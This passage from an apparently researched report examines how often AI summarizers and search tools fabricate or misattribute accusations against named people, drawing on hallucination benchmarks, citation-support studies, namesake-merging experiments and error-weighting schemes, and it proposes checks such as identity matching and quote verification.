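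Vectara's alternative explanation is that R1 "overhelps" by adding background that the article leaves out. Given two sentences about the television show *Weekly Idol*, for example, R1 called it South Korean, which is true but was not in the text. Vectara picked 50 pairs of summaries, one by each model, in which HHEM had flagged one summary and passed the other. Five people read them and found hallucinations in 46 of R1's summaries and 19 of V3's, but judged 33 of R1's and 7 of V3's benign, the FaithBench label for acceptable additions. The remaining cases, 13 for R1 and 12 for V3, were more serious, so nearly all of R1's extra errors in this sample were benign. Because of how Vectara picked the pairs, the proportions may be different in ordinary summaries.

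One of Vectara's examples of a benign addition comes from a crime report. Police searched a warehouse near the town of Ashbourne, found plants in what they called "an elaborate grow house", and arrested a man in his late 40s. R1's summary called the plants cannabis. Vectara says this was correct, and the man is unnamed, so it isn't a fabricated accusation. But R1 added the detail that makes growing the plants a crime, apparently because it was the most likely way to complete the story. The same tendency could produce a fabricated accusation in a report that names the suspect.

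R1's measured hallucination rate also depends on the detector. HHEM's judgments matched those of the human readers on 88 percent of R1's summaries in the sample. A language model asked whether each summary contained hallucinations matched them on only 14 percent, because it didn't flag most of the benign additions. Vectara sells HHEM and so has an interest in this comparison, but the result suggests that someone using a different detector could have found a much smaller gap between R1 and V3.

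### The EBU and BBC study

Many of the people who have sued over AI accusations say the accusations appeared in answers written from search results. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested answers more like these. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 news questions in May and June of that year. Some broadcasters added their own questions, bringing the total to more than 3,000 answers, but the main percentages come from 2,709 answers to the shared questions.

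Journalists rated each answer on accuracy, sourcing and context, and on whether it separated opinion from fact and whether it wrongly attributed opinions to the broadcaster. They found at least one significant issue in 45 percent of the answers, and an issue of any kind in 81 percent. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) defines a significant issue as one that could materially mislead the user. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31 percent of answers, followed by accuracy at 20 percent and context at 14 percent. These figures overlap because one answer can have several problems.

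Gemini had significant issues in 76 percent of its answers, mostly because of sourcing, compared with 30 to 37 percent for the other three assistants. Without Gemini, the overall figure would be about 34 percent. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51 percent in its first round of research to 37 percent. The broadcasters had asked the assistants to use the broadcasters' sources where possible, which most people don't do when they ask about the news.

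None of these percentages measures only claims that the source doesn't support, which are the ones that matter for a summary. The sourcing figure includes claims that the cited page doesn't support, but also answers that cite nothing, even if every sentence is true. The accuracy figure covers outdated information as well as invented details, according to a press release from the EBU (2025). In one example, Copilot relied on a 2023 article when it said that NATO had 30 members. Sweden had joined since then, bringing the number to 32. The journalists were right to mark the answer down, even though it accurately reported what its source said.

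Several of the questions could be answered by accusing a named person. Answers to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" had significant issues other than sourcing 40 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for "Where is Elon Musk from?" However, the rate was 47 percent for a question about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar, so the accusation isn't necessarily what made the Orbán question hard.

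AI assistants made several different errors when asked "Did Elon Musk do a Nazi salute?", a question about his gesture at a rally for Donald Trump's inauguration. Gemini relied on a satirical radio segment and altered a quotation from it. It also presented as fact a claim that the gesture was part of Musk's appeals to white supremacists, among others, although the Wikipedia page it mentioned attributed that claim to "some media outlets". Hagar and colleagues found the same loss of attribution in answers about TikTok. Copilot implied, without evidence, that public reaction to the alleged salute had led Musk to resign as an adviser to Trump. Perplexity, by contrast, found nothing about a salute on a Georgian broadcaster's website and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, Musk had not made one.

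The toolkit sorts errors into several dozen types, such as invented facts, altered quotes and false causal connections, but has no type for accusations against people. The published ratings therefore don't show how many of the inaccurate answers accused someone of something the source did not report. Two or three people could find out by rereading the 2,709 answers and marking every accusation.

### What each figure counts

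In studies of medical summaries, the error rate depends heavily on what the researcher counts. *Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) cites a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences and found hallucinations in 1.47 percent. Williams also told three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, to summarize clinical trial results using only the trial record. One annotator scored 51 of these summaries on a scale from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). The average score for unsupported claims was 1.55, so at least 45 percent of the summaries must have received the lowest score.

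Counting summaries instead of sentences explains some of the difference. If 1.47 percent of sentences contain an error and errors are independent, about 14 percent of ten-sentence summaries will contain at least one. The rest could come from differences in the models, the texts, or how strict the annotators were.

| Study | Texts | Who judged | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vectara, November 2025 | Summaries of one article | A detector | Summaries flagged as hallucinated | 3.3% (lowest), 13.6% (Gemini 3 Pro) |
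| EBU | Answers to news questions | Journalists | Answers with any significant issue | 45% |
| EBU | The same answers | Journalists | Answers with a significant accuracy issue | 20% |
| Asgari and colleagues | Clinical summaries | Clinicians | Sentences with a hallucination | 1.47% |
| Williams | Summaries of clinical trials | One annotator | Summaries with the lowest score for unsupported claims | At least 45% |

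The table is not a ranking, and averaging its last column would be misleading. Vectara's figures come closest to the first number we need for news articles of ordinary length, but they cover models from 2025, and many of the articles are technical.

### What share of the errors accuse someone

The closest thing to a count of invented accusations comes from speech recognition. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) tested Whisper, OpenAI's transcription model, on recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder. About 1 percent of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. The researchers judged 38 percent of these invented passages harmful because they described violence, made up associations between people or things, or implied a false authority. In one transcript, Whisper followed a remark about a boy and an umbrella with a claim that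 he had killed a number of people.

These results suggest that harmful inventions can be a large share of a model's errors, even when nothing in the source points toward violence. But Koenecke and colleagues used a much broader category than accusations. The boy with the umbrella isn't an identifiable person, so even an invented killing would not count as a fabricated accusation. Whisper also transcribes audio, so a long pause or an unclear word can cause errors that can't occur when a model summarizes a written article.

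In the medical study that Williams cites, Asgari and colleagues classified 44 percent of the hallucinations as major, meaning that they could affect a patient's diagnosis or care. The similarity to 38 percent is probably a coincidence, since one group of researchers was looking for danger to patients and the other for violence, false associations and false authority. The two figures therefore don't show that about two in five errors are serious whatever the subject, and neither can be used to estimate the share of errors that accuse someone.

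That share must also depend heavily on the document. A model can falsely accuse someone by changing one verb when it summarizes a court report, but it has almost no opportunity to accuse anyone when it summarizes a manual for an electronic device, however many errors it makes.

#### Biographies written from memory

*MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026) tests what models write about a person when they have no source, where invented accusations could also appear. Martin Monperrus, a software researcher, asked models for a "biography of Martin Monperrus" and checked the answers against his own life. Of the 33 models listed, 13 made no errors, and the other 20 made at least 96 between them. They gave him the wrong birth year, doctorate and employers, and credited him with awards he never won and software he didn't write. None of the errors he describes accuses him of anything, and some are flattering.

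Newer models didn't always make fewer errors. GPT-5 made none, but the later GPT-5.1 made two, and Gemini 3 Pro made four while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash made none. Errors are also easier to avoid in a shorter biography, and the longest biography was about eight times the length of the shortest.

This is reassuring for Monperrus but is weak evidence about other people. He chose himself partly because he has no known namesakes, which rules out mistaken identity, one of the most likely causes of a false accusation. The models' errors about him involve doctorates and prizes, presumably because their training data about him concerns software and universities. If errors depend on what a model has learned to associate with a name, a court reporter, whose name appears alongside crimes, would get different errors. ChatGPT falsely called Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, a murderer after he asked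 it a similar question.

Because the models had no document to work from, the results also don't show how faithfully they would summarize an article about someone.

Monperrus also tested whether language models could find the errors. Gemini 3 Pro found 87.5 percent of them, with almost no false alarms. But each model only had to match the text against a list he gave it of false facts he had already found, and a newly invented crime would not be on that list.

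### How many summaries a count would need

Counting unsupported accusations directly would avoid having to guess what share of errors they make up. The rarer they are, the more summaries the count would need.

Suppose that a fraction *p* of all summaries contain a fabricated accusation. The chance that a random sample of *n* summaries contains none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If readers find none, the usual 95 percent upper limit is the value of *p* at which such a clean sample would have had only a 5 percent chance:

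(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

For small *p*, the solution is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To rule out a rate as high as 1 in 10,000, readers would have to check about 30,000 summaries and find no fabricated accusations. The table applies the formula to some existing collections. Nobody has checked these collections for fabricated accusations, so the limits would apply only if a check found none.

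| Summaries or answers checked, with no fabricated accusation found | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 660 (FaithBench) | 1 in 220 |
| 2,709 (EBU) | 1 in 900 |
| 7,731 (one for each of Vectara's new articles) | 1 in 2,600 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

Even if the EBU's answers had contained no false accusations, the true rate could still be 1 in 900. At that rate, a service that writes a million summaries a day would produce more than a thousand false accusations daily.

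A single fabricated accusation in a sample of 30,000 summaries raises the upper limit to about 1 in 6,300. Readers would then have to check about 47,000 summaries in total, without finding a second accusation, to bring the limit back to 1 in 10,000. This makes it hard for a developer to show that a fairly good model meets the target. If a model's true rate were 1 in 20,000, half the target, a sample of 30,000 would still contain at least one fabricated accusation 78 percent of the time.

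The formula also assumes that the summaries are independent. Summarizing 300 articles 100 times each would produce 30,000 summaries but test the model on very few people. If its errors depend on whose name is in the article, as the name-swapping experiments suggest, the sample needs many different names, including those of people who aren't famous.

At two minutes each, checking 30,000 summaries would take 1,000 hours. But most of them won't accuse anyone, and a program could set those aside first. If 5 percent contain an accusation, true or false, people would need to read only 1,500, which would take about 50 hours. If the program misses a tenth of the fabricated accusations, though, finding none in 30,000 summaries rules out only rates above 1 in 9,000.

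Estimating the rate takes far more summaries than showing that it is low. To get within about 20 percent of the true rate, a researcher needs to find roughly 100 fabricated accusations. If 1 in 10,000 summaries contains one, that requires checking about a million summaries.

Researchers could check fewer summaries if they sampled documents where accusations are likely. Suppose that 2 percent of all summaries are of crime reports, and that these contain all the fabricated accusations. An overall rate of 1 in 10,000 is then a rate of 1 in 200 for crime reports, and 20,000 summaries of crime reports should contain about 100 fabricated accusations. Both rates would be correct, so anyone who publishes one has to say which summaries it covers. To calculate the overall rate from the rate for crime reports, researchers would also need to know what share of all summaries are of crime reports, which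 is information held by the companies that run the services.

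## Whether retrieval and citations prevent false accusations

Google told the Munich court that people could check an AI Overview against the pages it links to. Such checking would protect Paul Orme only if the links led to pages that exposed the mistake and someone opened them. Search systems can also go wrong at several points before a reader sees any links.

### From the query to the links

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. The logs include the models' search queries, the results they received and the links they showed. With these logs as a guide, we can follow a question such as "Who is Paul Orme?" from query to answer and identify where a false accusation could enter.

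The model first turns the question into search queries, about three per question for ChatGPT. The words in the first query come mostly from the conversation. Later queries use more words from earlier results, adding names, dates and places. This usually helps, but if the first results include a report of another Paul Orme's fraud conviction in 2015, the model may then search for "Paul Orme fraud conviction", which will find more pages about the wrong man. A user can cause the same problem by putting a suspicion in the question, as in the Munich search.

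The search engine then returns about 43 results per question for ChatGPT and 14 for DeepSeek. A search for a name can return pages about anyone with that name, as well as articles published under it. This is how an AI summary could attribute a namesake's crimes to the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac, and defendants' crimes to Martin Bernklau, the court reporter who wrote about them.

Some retrieved pages will be wrong. The journalist Thomas Germain published a blog post claiming he had won a hot-dog-eating championship that never took place. A day later, Google ranked him first among hot-dog-eating tech journalists and cited his win, according to *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a *New York Times* article republished by the *Miami Herald*. Somebody with a grudge could presumably plant an accusation the same way.

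AI search tools also cite pages written by language models. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, asked four of these tools 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, then ran the cited pages through a program that detects AI-written text. It flagged about 16 percent of them. AI-written pages aren't necessarily false, but if one model invents a crime, another could cite the page and repeat the accusation faithfully.

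Many systems then choose short passages from the pages. A hundred words from the middle of a court report may name a defendant, a witness and a lawyer without making clear who is who. James Keene, for example, must often appear in the same passage as the suspected killer he informed on. *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech* (2026) compares the names that a language model and research assistants gave to speakers at public meetings. When the two names didn't match, the name the model chose appeared elsewhere in the transcript 86 percent of the time, which suggests that the model had usually attributed one real speaker's words to another.

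The model then writes the answer, but it doesn't use only the pages it found. Amani and colleagues split answers into single claims and had language models check them against the pages. At least 15 to 20 percent of the claims had no support in any page the system had cited or received. These claims probably came from the model's memory, and they were less accurate. ChatGPT's unsupported claims averaged 2.84 out of 5 for factuality, compared with 3.47 for claims supported by the link beside them.

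Searching still helped three of the four models that Amani and colleagues tested. They gave each model the same 1,000 prompts, and whenever a model chose to search, they also had it answer with search turned off. Searching raised the average factuality score from 2.81 to 3.50 for GPT-5.3, from 3.30 to 3.81 for Grok 4.3 and from 2.50 to 3.13 for DeepSeek's model. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which searched most often, scored slightly lower with search (3.29) than without it (3.41).

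Finally, only 30 to 46 percent of claims, depending on the system, were supported by the link that followed them. Some of the rest were supported by a link elsewhere in the answer. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14 to 53 percent were supported only by a page that the model had received but never cited. A reader checking the claim "convicted of fraud" may therefore open an unrelated page, while the page the claim came from isn't listed.

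### Links that the model adds afterwards

A model can also write a sentence first and then look for a page to cite for it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls this post-rationalization and points out that even a correct citation doesn't prove the model used the page.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, measured how easily a model can be made to change its citations. They gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, a question and five passages, and told it to end every sentence with one citation. They then copied four words from one of its sentences to the end of a passage it had not cited for that sentence, and asked the question again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary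 of a Batman cartoon, although the article about Ledger was still among the passages.

The citation moved to the altered passage for 9 to 15 percent of sentences on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3 percent on a set based on other web pages. Three versions of the model that developers had trained further by rewarding correct answers did no better overall. The model is far smaller than those behind commercial search tools, so its rates may not apply to them. But the experiment shows how a false accusation could end up with a convincing link. If a model adds "convicted of fraud" from memory, it may cite whichever page contains similar words, even if that page is about someone else's trial. A checking program that only compares wording would make the same mistake.

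Some research tools use several models, with one writing notes and another turning them into a report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) gives separate labels to sentences that the notes don't support and to supported sentences that lost their citations. The distinction matters to someone named in the report because an unsupported sentence may be a new accusation, while a lost citation makes a true claim hard to check.

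### Two people with one name

A summary can be false even when a source page supports every sentence in it. *AmbigDocs* (2024) uses the term "merged answer" for an answer that mixes facts about different people or things with the same name without distinguishing between them.

Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, collected 500 names that are each shared by several Wikipedia entries, 4.6 on average. They gave language models five passages retrieved by searching for each name and asked for a biography. In one biography, Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970, but the birth year belongs to a swimmer and the death year to a man known for American football. An early version of Meta's Llama merged the two men even though the passages had titles such as "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)".

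A program that checks one fact at a time would give this biography a perfect score, because Wikipedia supports each fact for one Dick Hanley or another. Chiang and Lee instead grouped the facts that a reader would take to be about one person and checked the whole group against one person's page. People applied both methods to 100 biographies from each of three models. Checking facts as a group lowered the share of supported facts from 94.8 to 78.4 percent for Llama and from 98.3 to 92.1 percent for the early 2023 version of ChatGPT, which usually wrote separate biographies for separate people.

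Newer models have replaced all of these and may well handle the same names better. But Wikipedia is an easy case, because its titles distinguish people who share a name. A newspaper has no reason to put "Paul Orme (fund manager)" in a headline, and the 2015 court report may give only a name, an age and a town. Chiang and Lee also expected the open web to be harder.

When their models wrote a biography that covered only one of several people with the same name, it was about the person with the most-viewed Wikipedia page only about half the time. Being better known than an offender with the same name may therefore offer little protection.

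### Citation recall and precision

The usual measures of citation quality come from Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*. Citation recall is the share of sentences that their citations fully support, and citation precision is the share of citations that help support their sentences:

citation recall = fully supported sentences / sentences that make a claim about the world

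citation precision = citations that help / all citations

To decide whether citations support a sentence, annotators use the "According to the source" test of Rashkin and colleagues.

Suppose a search for Orme finds three pages. Page 1 is the newspaper article about the missing money. Page 2 is a 2015 court report about the fraud conviction of a different Paul Orme. Page 3 is the council's web page about the fund, which pays for repairs to village halls. The model writes four sentences.

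| Sentence in the summary | Pages cited | Fully supported? | Citations that help |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paul Orme runs the fund, which pays for repairs to village halls." | 1 and 3 | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| "An auditor told the council that £40,000 is missing." | 1 | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| "Orme was convicted of fraud in 2015." | 2 | Apparently | 1 of 1 |
| "Police have charged him with theft." | 1 | No | 0 of 1 |

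Citation recall is 3/4, or 75 percent, and citation precision is 4/5, or 80 percent. The invented charge lowers both scores, but the other man's conviction counts as supported in both. If the model had left out the last sentence, both scores would be 100 percent even though the summary would still describe Orme as a convicted fraudster.

If an annotator noticed that the man in the court report was twenty years older and lived in another town, the third sentence would count as unsupported, and the scores for the full summary would fall to 50 and 60 percent. The scores therefore depend on whether annotators check who each page is about, which the formulas don't require.

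The first sentence raises another difficulty, because neither page supports all of it. Liu and colleagues count a citation that supports part of a sentence as helpful if no single citation supports the whole sentence but the citations together do. This is fair, since search summaries are largely meant to combine pages. But "Orme, convicted of fraud in 2015, runs the fund", with links to pages 1 and 2, would pass in the same way.

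### What tests of search tools have found

In early 2023, Liu and colleagues had people evaluate answers from four AI search tools, including Microsoft's Bing Chat and Perplexity. On average, citations fully supported only 51.5 percent of the sentences in the answers, and 74.5 percent of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Answers that people found more helpful tended to have less accurate citations. The researchers suspected this was because some tools copied sentences from web pages, which made the citations accurate but often filled the answer with irrelevant material.

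Two years later, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked each tool for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The researchers chose excerpts that an ordinary Google search could trace within its first three results. According to CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, the tools answered more than 60 percent of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37 percent for Perplexity to 94 percent for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 of its 200 answers, and never declined to answer.

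More than half of the answers from Gemini and Grok 3 included invented or broken links. Invented links now seem much rarer. Amani and colleagues found that they made up 1 to 2 percent of citations, though the study used ordinary questions rather than excerpts. With fewer invented links, readers see fewer error pages that would warn them something is wrong, but a working link to the wrong article can still pass for evidence.

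The Tow Center's task was also unusual, as CJR acknowledges, and the researchers ran each query only once. They asked the tools which article a paragraph came from, while most people ask what happened. The test is therefore better evidence that the tools cited sources they had not correctly identified than of how often an ordinary answer is wrong.

Results for "deep research" tools, which read many pages and write long reports, vary widely. *DeepTRACE* (2025) reports citation accuracy of 40 to 80 percent and finds that tools with long lists of sources often leave many of them uncited. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes one benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78 to 94 percent and another on which the best system scored 65 percent for citation quality. The tests differ too much to show whether the tools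 are improving.

### The Oumi analysis of AI Overviews

The *New York Times* asked Oumi, an AI startup, to test Google's AI Overviews on 4,326 searches. Oumi ran them in October 2025, when Google used Gemini 2 for the most complex questions, and again in February 2026, after the change to Gemini 3. The share of correct answers rose from 85 to 91 percent. But according to the *Miami Herald* version of the *Times* article, the linked pages didn't fully support 56 percent of the correct answers in February, up from 37 percent in October, which suggests that the answers became harder to check.

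*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), Oumi's own account, shows that the second comparison is less solid than the first. The second comparison covers only the 158 questions for which Oumi could reliably collect both overviews and their sources. Its percentages are shares of all answers, and as shares of correct answers they would be about 42 and 60 percent. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but with so few questions, the rise in the share of all answers could be anywhere from roughly 8 to 30 percentage points.

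Oumi could assess more of the February answers. Of 1,609 overviews, 39 percent were correct and fully supported, 52 percent were correct but contained at least one unsupported claim, and 9 percent were wrong. The linked text supported only 67 percent of the individual claims.

Google said the study had "serious holes". Its spokesperson objected that the questions came from SimpleQA, an OpenAI test that contains errors and doesn't reflect what people search for. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* adds that OpenAI chose questions that at least one model had failed and designed the test for models without web access. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about 3 percentage points of their scores on a corrected version that Google prefers.

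The errors in SimpleQA cast doubt on the accuracy figures but have little effect on the findings about whether links support claims, because Oumi compared each claim with the linked text. The objection that the questions are unusual is stronger because it applies to both the accuracy and support results. Oumi also used a language model to judge support, and the hand check that Webb describes covered only 25 accurate overviews.

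Google's links often point to a particular passage, and Oumi compared the answer with only that passage. Webb acknowledges that an overview may have used text from elsewhere on the page, so some of the claims that Oumi counted as unsupported may have support there.

A larger study that used whole pages found far fewer unsupported claims. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and checked 98,020 claims from the resulting overviews against the full text of the cited pages. They classed 11.0 percent as unsupported. No cited page mentioned 7.0 percent of the claims, a cited page contradicted 2.7 percent, and the cited pages disagreed about 1.4 percent. The researchers did not read linked social media posts. They calculate that the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3 percent if every doubtful claim that those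 posts could have supported was in fact supported.

The two studies used very different questions. About half of the trending searches were about sports, while SimpleQA questions are about obscure facts. A search for a local fund manager is probably more like a SimpleQA question, so Oumi's results may be the better guide to what would happen to Orme. But neither study counted accusations. Xu and colleagues also compared each claim with all the cited pages together, so a claim that attributed a namesake's conviction to the wrong person could have counted as supported.

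### Whether readers open the links

Readers can catch some errors by opening the linked source. When Oumi asked what year Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, the overview linked to the right website but said there was no record of his induction, even though his name is on the site's list.

Few readers click through to the sources cited in AI summaries. For Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, 900 American adults let researchers track their browsing in March 2025. They clicked a link inside the AI summary on 1 percent of visits to search pages that had a summary. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8 percent of those visits, compared with 15 percent when there was no summary. They stopped browsing altogether after 26 percent of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16 percent without one.

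Pew Research Center may have missed some clicks, because it collected at most three links per summary and ran the searches again in April to see what the pages contained. Searches that produce summaries also differ from those that don't, so the summaries may not be the only reason for the drop from 15 to 8 percent. Xu and colleagues cite stronger evidence, a randomized experiment in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38 percent.

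If 1,000 people saw a false accusation against Orme and behaved like the people in Pew's study, about ten would open a cited page. More might open one to check a criminal conviction than a recipe or a train time, especially if they were about to hire him, but none of these studies measured that.

Not all ten of those readers would discover the mistake. Anyone who opened page 2 would find a real report of a Paul Orme convicted of fraud and would probably become more certain that the summary was right. Anyone checking the theft charge would have to read the whole newspaper article to be sure it didn't report one. AI Overviews also cite a median of eight pages, so a reader who opens one or two may miss the one that matters.

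Links still help the accused person find out where a claim came from, and they let journalists and researchers audit the system. But they do little to protect the accused from readers who believe the summary without checking it.

### Stopping an accusation before anyone reads it

A search system could instead do some of the checking itself. It can avoid merging namesakes by identifying which person the question is about before it combines any pages. *mimeo* (2026) describes a tool that collects an expert's public work. The tool first searches to check whether the name could belong to several notable people. If it could, the tool prompts the user to choose, or stops if no user is available. That check would help with an economist who shares a name with a basketball coach, but it might not help Orme, since neither he nor his namesake is notable.

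In *Agentic Framework for Political Biography Extraction*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) give their system details such as a politician's full name, birth year, nationality and known offices before it searches. The system stores the passages it relies on with links to their sources. Searching and writing up the evidence cost about $0.15 per person. The researchers didn't test how many mix-ups between people these details prevented, and a search engine often starts with only a name.

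Language models are also unreliable at deciding whether two records describe the same person. In *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), two Claude models examined 372 pairs of similar author names and agreed on only 42 percent. Both were confident that seven of the pairs were the same person, but one of those pairs was two people with different Korean given names and shared coauthors. When the details don't settle whether two pages describe the same person, the system should keep them separate, because merging them wrongly can falsely attribute one person's crime to another, which is worse than leaving a biography incomplete.

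Checking quotations is simpler. Volokh proposed it for chatbots, and a search system already has the pages needed to do it. The system could require the model to quote the exact sentence behind each accusation, and an ordinary program could then search the cited page for that sentence. This would expose invented quotations and sources. If Keene's account is right, it would also have stopped the claim that Wikipedia reported his life sentence. But the check would not catch a genuine quotation applied to the wrong person. "He was sentenced to life" would pass whether the model applied it to Keene or to the prisoner he informed on.

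A stricter rule would forbid the model to link a name to a crime unless a single source explicitly makes that link. This rule would probably have protected Bernklau, since presumably none of his articles accused him. It should also stop a model from answering "yes" merely because a user's query puts a name next to the word "fraud". But a program would have to judge whether the source makes the accusation, and such programs are weakest on claims that reuse the source's wording.

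The rule wouldn't protect Orme from his namesake, because page 2 explicitly links the name Paul Orme to fraud. The source would also have to identify him as the man who runs the fund, for example by his employer, his age and town, or a photograph. A system therefore needs both to require one explicit source, to guard against swapped roles, and to match identities, to guard against merged namesakes.

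Google already seems to show AI Overviews less often for some sensitive subjects. Xu and colleagues found them on 7.5 percent of political searches and 9.6 percent of searches about law and government, compared with 13.7 percent overall. But filtering by subject is a crude way to prevent false accusations, because a search for an athlete or a musician can also return a false criminal record. Overviews appeared for 48 percent of searches beginning with "who" and 40 percent of those beginning with "did", which are natural ways to ask about a person and what they may have done.

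None of these studies tested the stricter rule on accusations. A researcher could test it by searching for people who share a name with a known offender, with the rule on and off, and counting the false accusations in each set of answers. The test should also count true accusations that the rule removes. For example, if one page reports that police have charged the fund's manager, and only another page names Orme as the manager, the rule would leave out a real charge.

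## Scoring accusations more heavily than other errors

Researchers can score a model's summaries with a weighted sum that counts each false accusation as several ordinary errors. Or they can leave the overall score alone and publish the accusation rate beside it. A developer can also set a limit on accusations and refuse to release a model that exceeds it.

### How a weight changes the ranking

Suppose models A and B summarize the same 1,000 articles. A makes 50 unsupported claims, one of which is an accusation. B makes only 30, but five of them are accusations. If an accusation counts as *w* errors and any other unsupported claim counts as one, then

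score = other unsupported claims + *w* × accusations

A scores 49 + *w* and B scores 25 + 5*w*. A higher score is worse.

| Weight on an accusation | Model A | Model B | Worse model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 30 | A |
| 5 | 54 | 50 | A |
| 6 | 55 | 55 | Neither |
| 10 | 59 | 75 | B |
| 25 | 74 | 150 | B |

The ranking changes at a weight of 6, which is the difference in other errors divided by the difference in accusations:

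crossover weight = (49 − 25) / (5 − 1) = 6

A is the better choice for anyone who thinks a false criminal charge is more than six times as bad as a wrong weekday, even though A makes two-thirds more errors.

People don't always need to agree on the weight to agree on which model is better. Nobody can prove that a false charge is as bad as 10 wrong weekdays and not 100, but someone using either weight would choose A. Two people would choose differently only if one's weight was below 6 and the other's was above it. A benchmark could therefore publish the crossover weight for each pair of leading models, and readers could decide whether their own weight is above or below it. If one model made fewer accusations and also fewer errors of every other kind, it would win at any weight.

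### Weights in translation and medicine

Researchers who evaluate machine translation already use weights like these. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), people mark each error in a translation and label its type and severity. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had professional translators apply a version of it to ten sets of human and machine translations in each of two language pairs. The researchers counted a minor punctuation error as 0.1, any other minor error as 1, a major error as 5, and a passage too garbled to assess as 25.

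Freitag and colleagues chose the weight of 5 for major errors by testing how it affected the ranking of systems, not by judging harm. They tried weights from 1 to 10 and resampled their data to see how stable the ranking was at each one. A weight of 5 gave the best balance between keeping the ranking stable and telling the systems apart, although the MQM standard recommends 10. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a benchmark for medical advice, weights mild, moderate and severe harms in the ratio 1:8:24, also to keep the ranking stable.

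This method addresses the complaint that someone made the weights up, but it doesn't show that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one. It could also work badly for accusations because they are rare. A large weight makes the score depend on a handful of sentences, so a search for the most stable ranking would tend to select a small weight, however much a false accusation harms the person named.

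The MQM results also suggest that the choice of weights had little effect on the rankings. The MQM ranking of the English-to-German translations differed sharply from the official one, which was based on ratings from a mix of researchers and translators. One human translation, for example, rose from tenth place to third. The weights were probably not the reason, because the same translation also came third when professional translators simply rated each passage from 0 to 6. Ranking the translations by major errors alone also gave almost the same order as the full MQM score, since the systems that made more major errors were mostly worse overall.

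Weights change a ranking when models trade one kind of error for another, as A and B do. Nobody knows how often real summarizers differ in this way, because researchers haven't counted the accusations that summarizers fabricate. Publishing both weighted and unweighted scores is one way to find out. *Tracing the Cascade* (2026), which evaluates AI agents on scientific tasks, gives extra weight to errors about concepts that many others depend on, but also reports an unweighted score so that readers can compare the results with older benchmarks. If the two scores ranked summarizers in nearly the same order, the choice of weight would hardly matter.

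### Deciding which errors are serious

A weight is useful only if annotators can agree on which errors get it. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), the clinical study that Williams cites, counted an error as major only if it could affect the patient's diagnosis or care. The study recruited 50 doctors to check AI-written notes against transcripts of mock consultations. Two doctors reviewed each sentence, and a clinician with more than 20 years of experience settled disagreements.

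The doctors found 1,712 omitted sentences and 191 sentences with hallucinations, a ratio of about nine to one. Among major errors, the ratio was only a little over three to one (286 to 84). A hallucinated sentence was much more likely to be a major error than an omitted one, so a score that counted every error equally would have understated how much hallucinations contributed to the problem.

In *Beyond Truth Discovery*, Yao, Dasari and colleagues (2026) judge how serious a false claim is by whether people affected by a disaster are likely to believe it and whether believing it could have dangerous consequences. They had three people answer yes or no to both questions for each of 600 false claims from Reddit posts about hurricanes and wildfires. A false report that a hurricane had flooded Disney World was believable but fairly harmless. A claim that the storm had exposed trafficking tunnels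 under the park could do more damage, but few people would believe it. The most serious claims were both believable and harmful, such as the claim that survivors would have to repay $750 in disaster aid.

By this standard, "Orme was charged with theft" belongs in the most serious group because it sounds like ordinary local news. But Yao and colleagues defined harm mainly by effects on public safety and disaster response, so their labels would miss most damage to one person's reputation. A benchmark for accusations would need its own question about harm, or would have to follow defamation per se and treat the content of the accusation as enough to establish harm.

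The annotators agreed fairly well. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, they scored 0.71 and 0.66 for believability on the two disasters, and 0.76 and 0.62 for harm. With examples of human judgments in its prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 0.80 for agreement with the annotators' majority view on believability but only 0.48 on harm. A developer who used a model like this to assign weights would therefore get many weights that people disagreed with.

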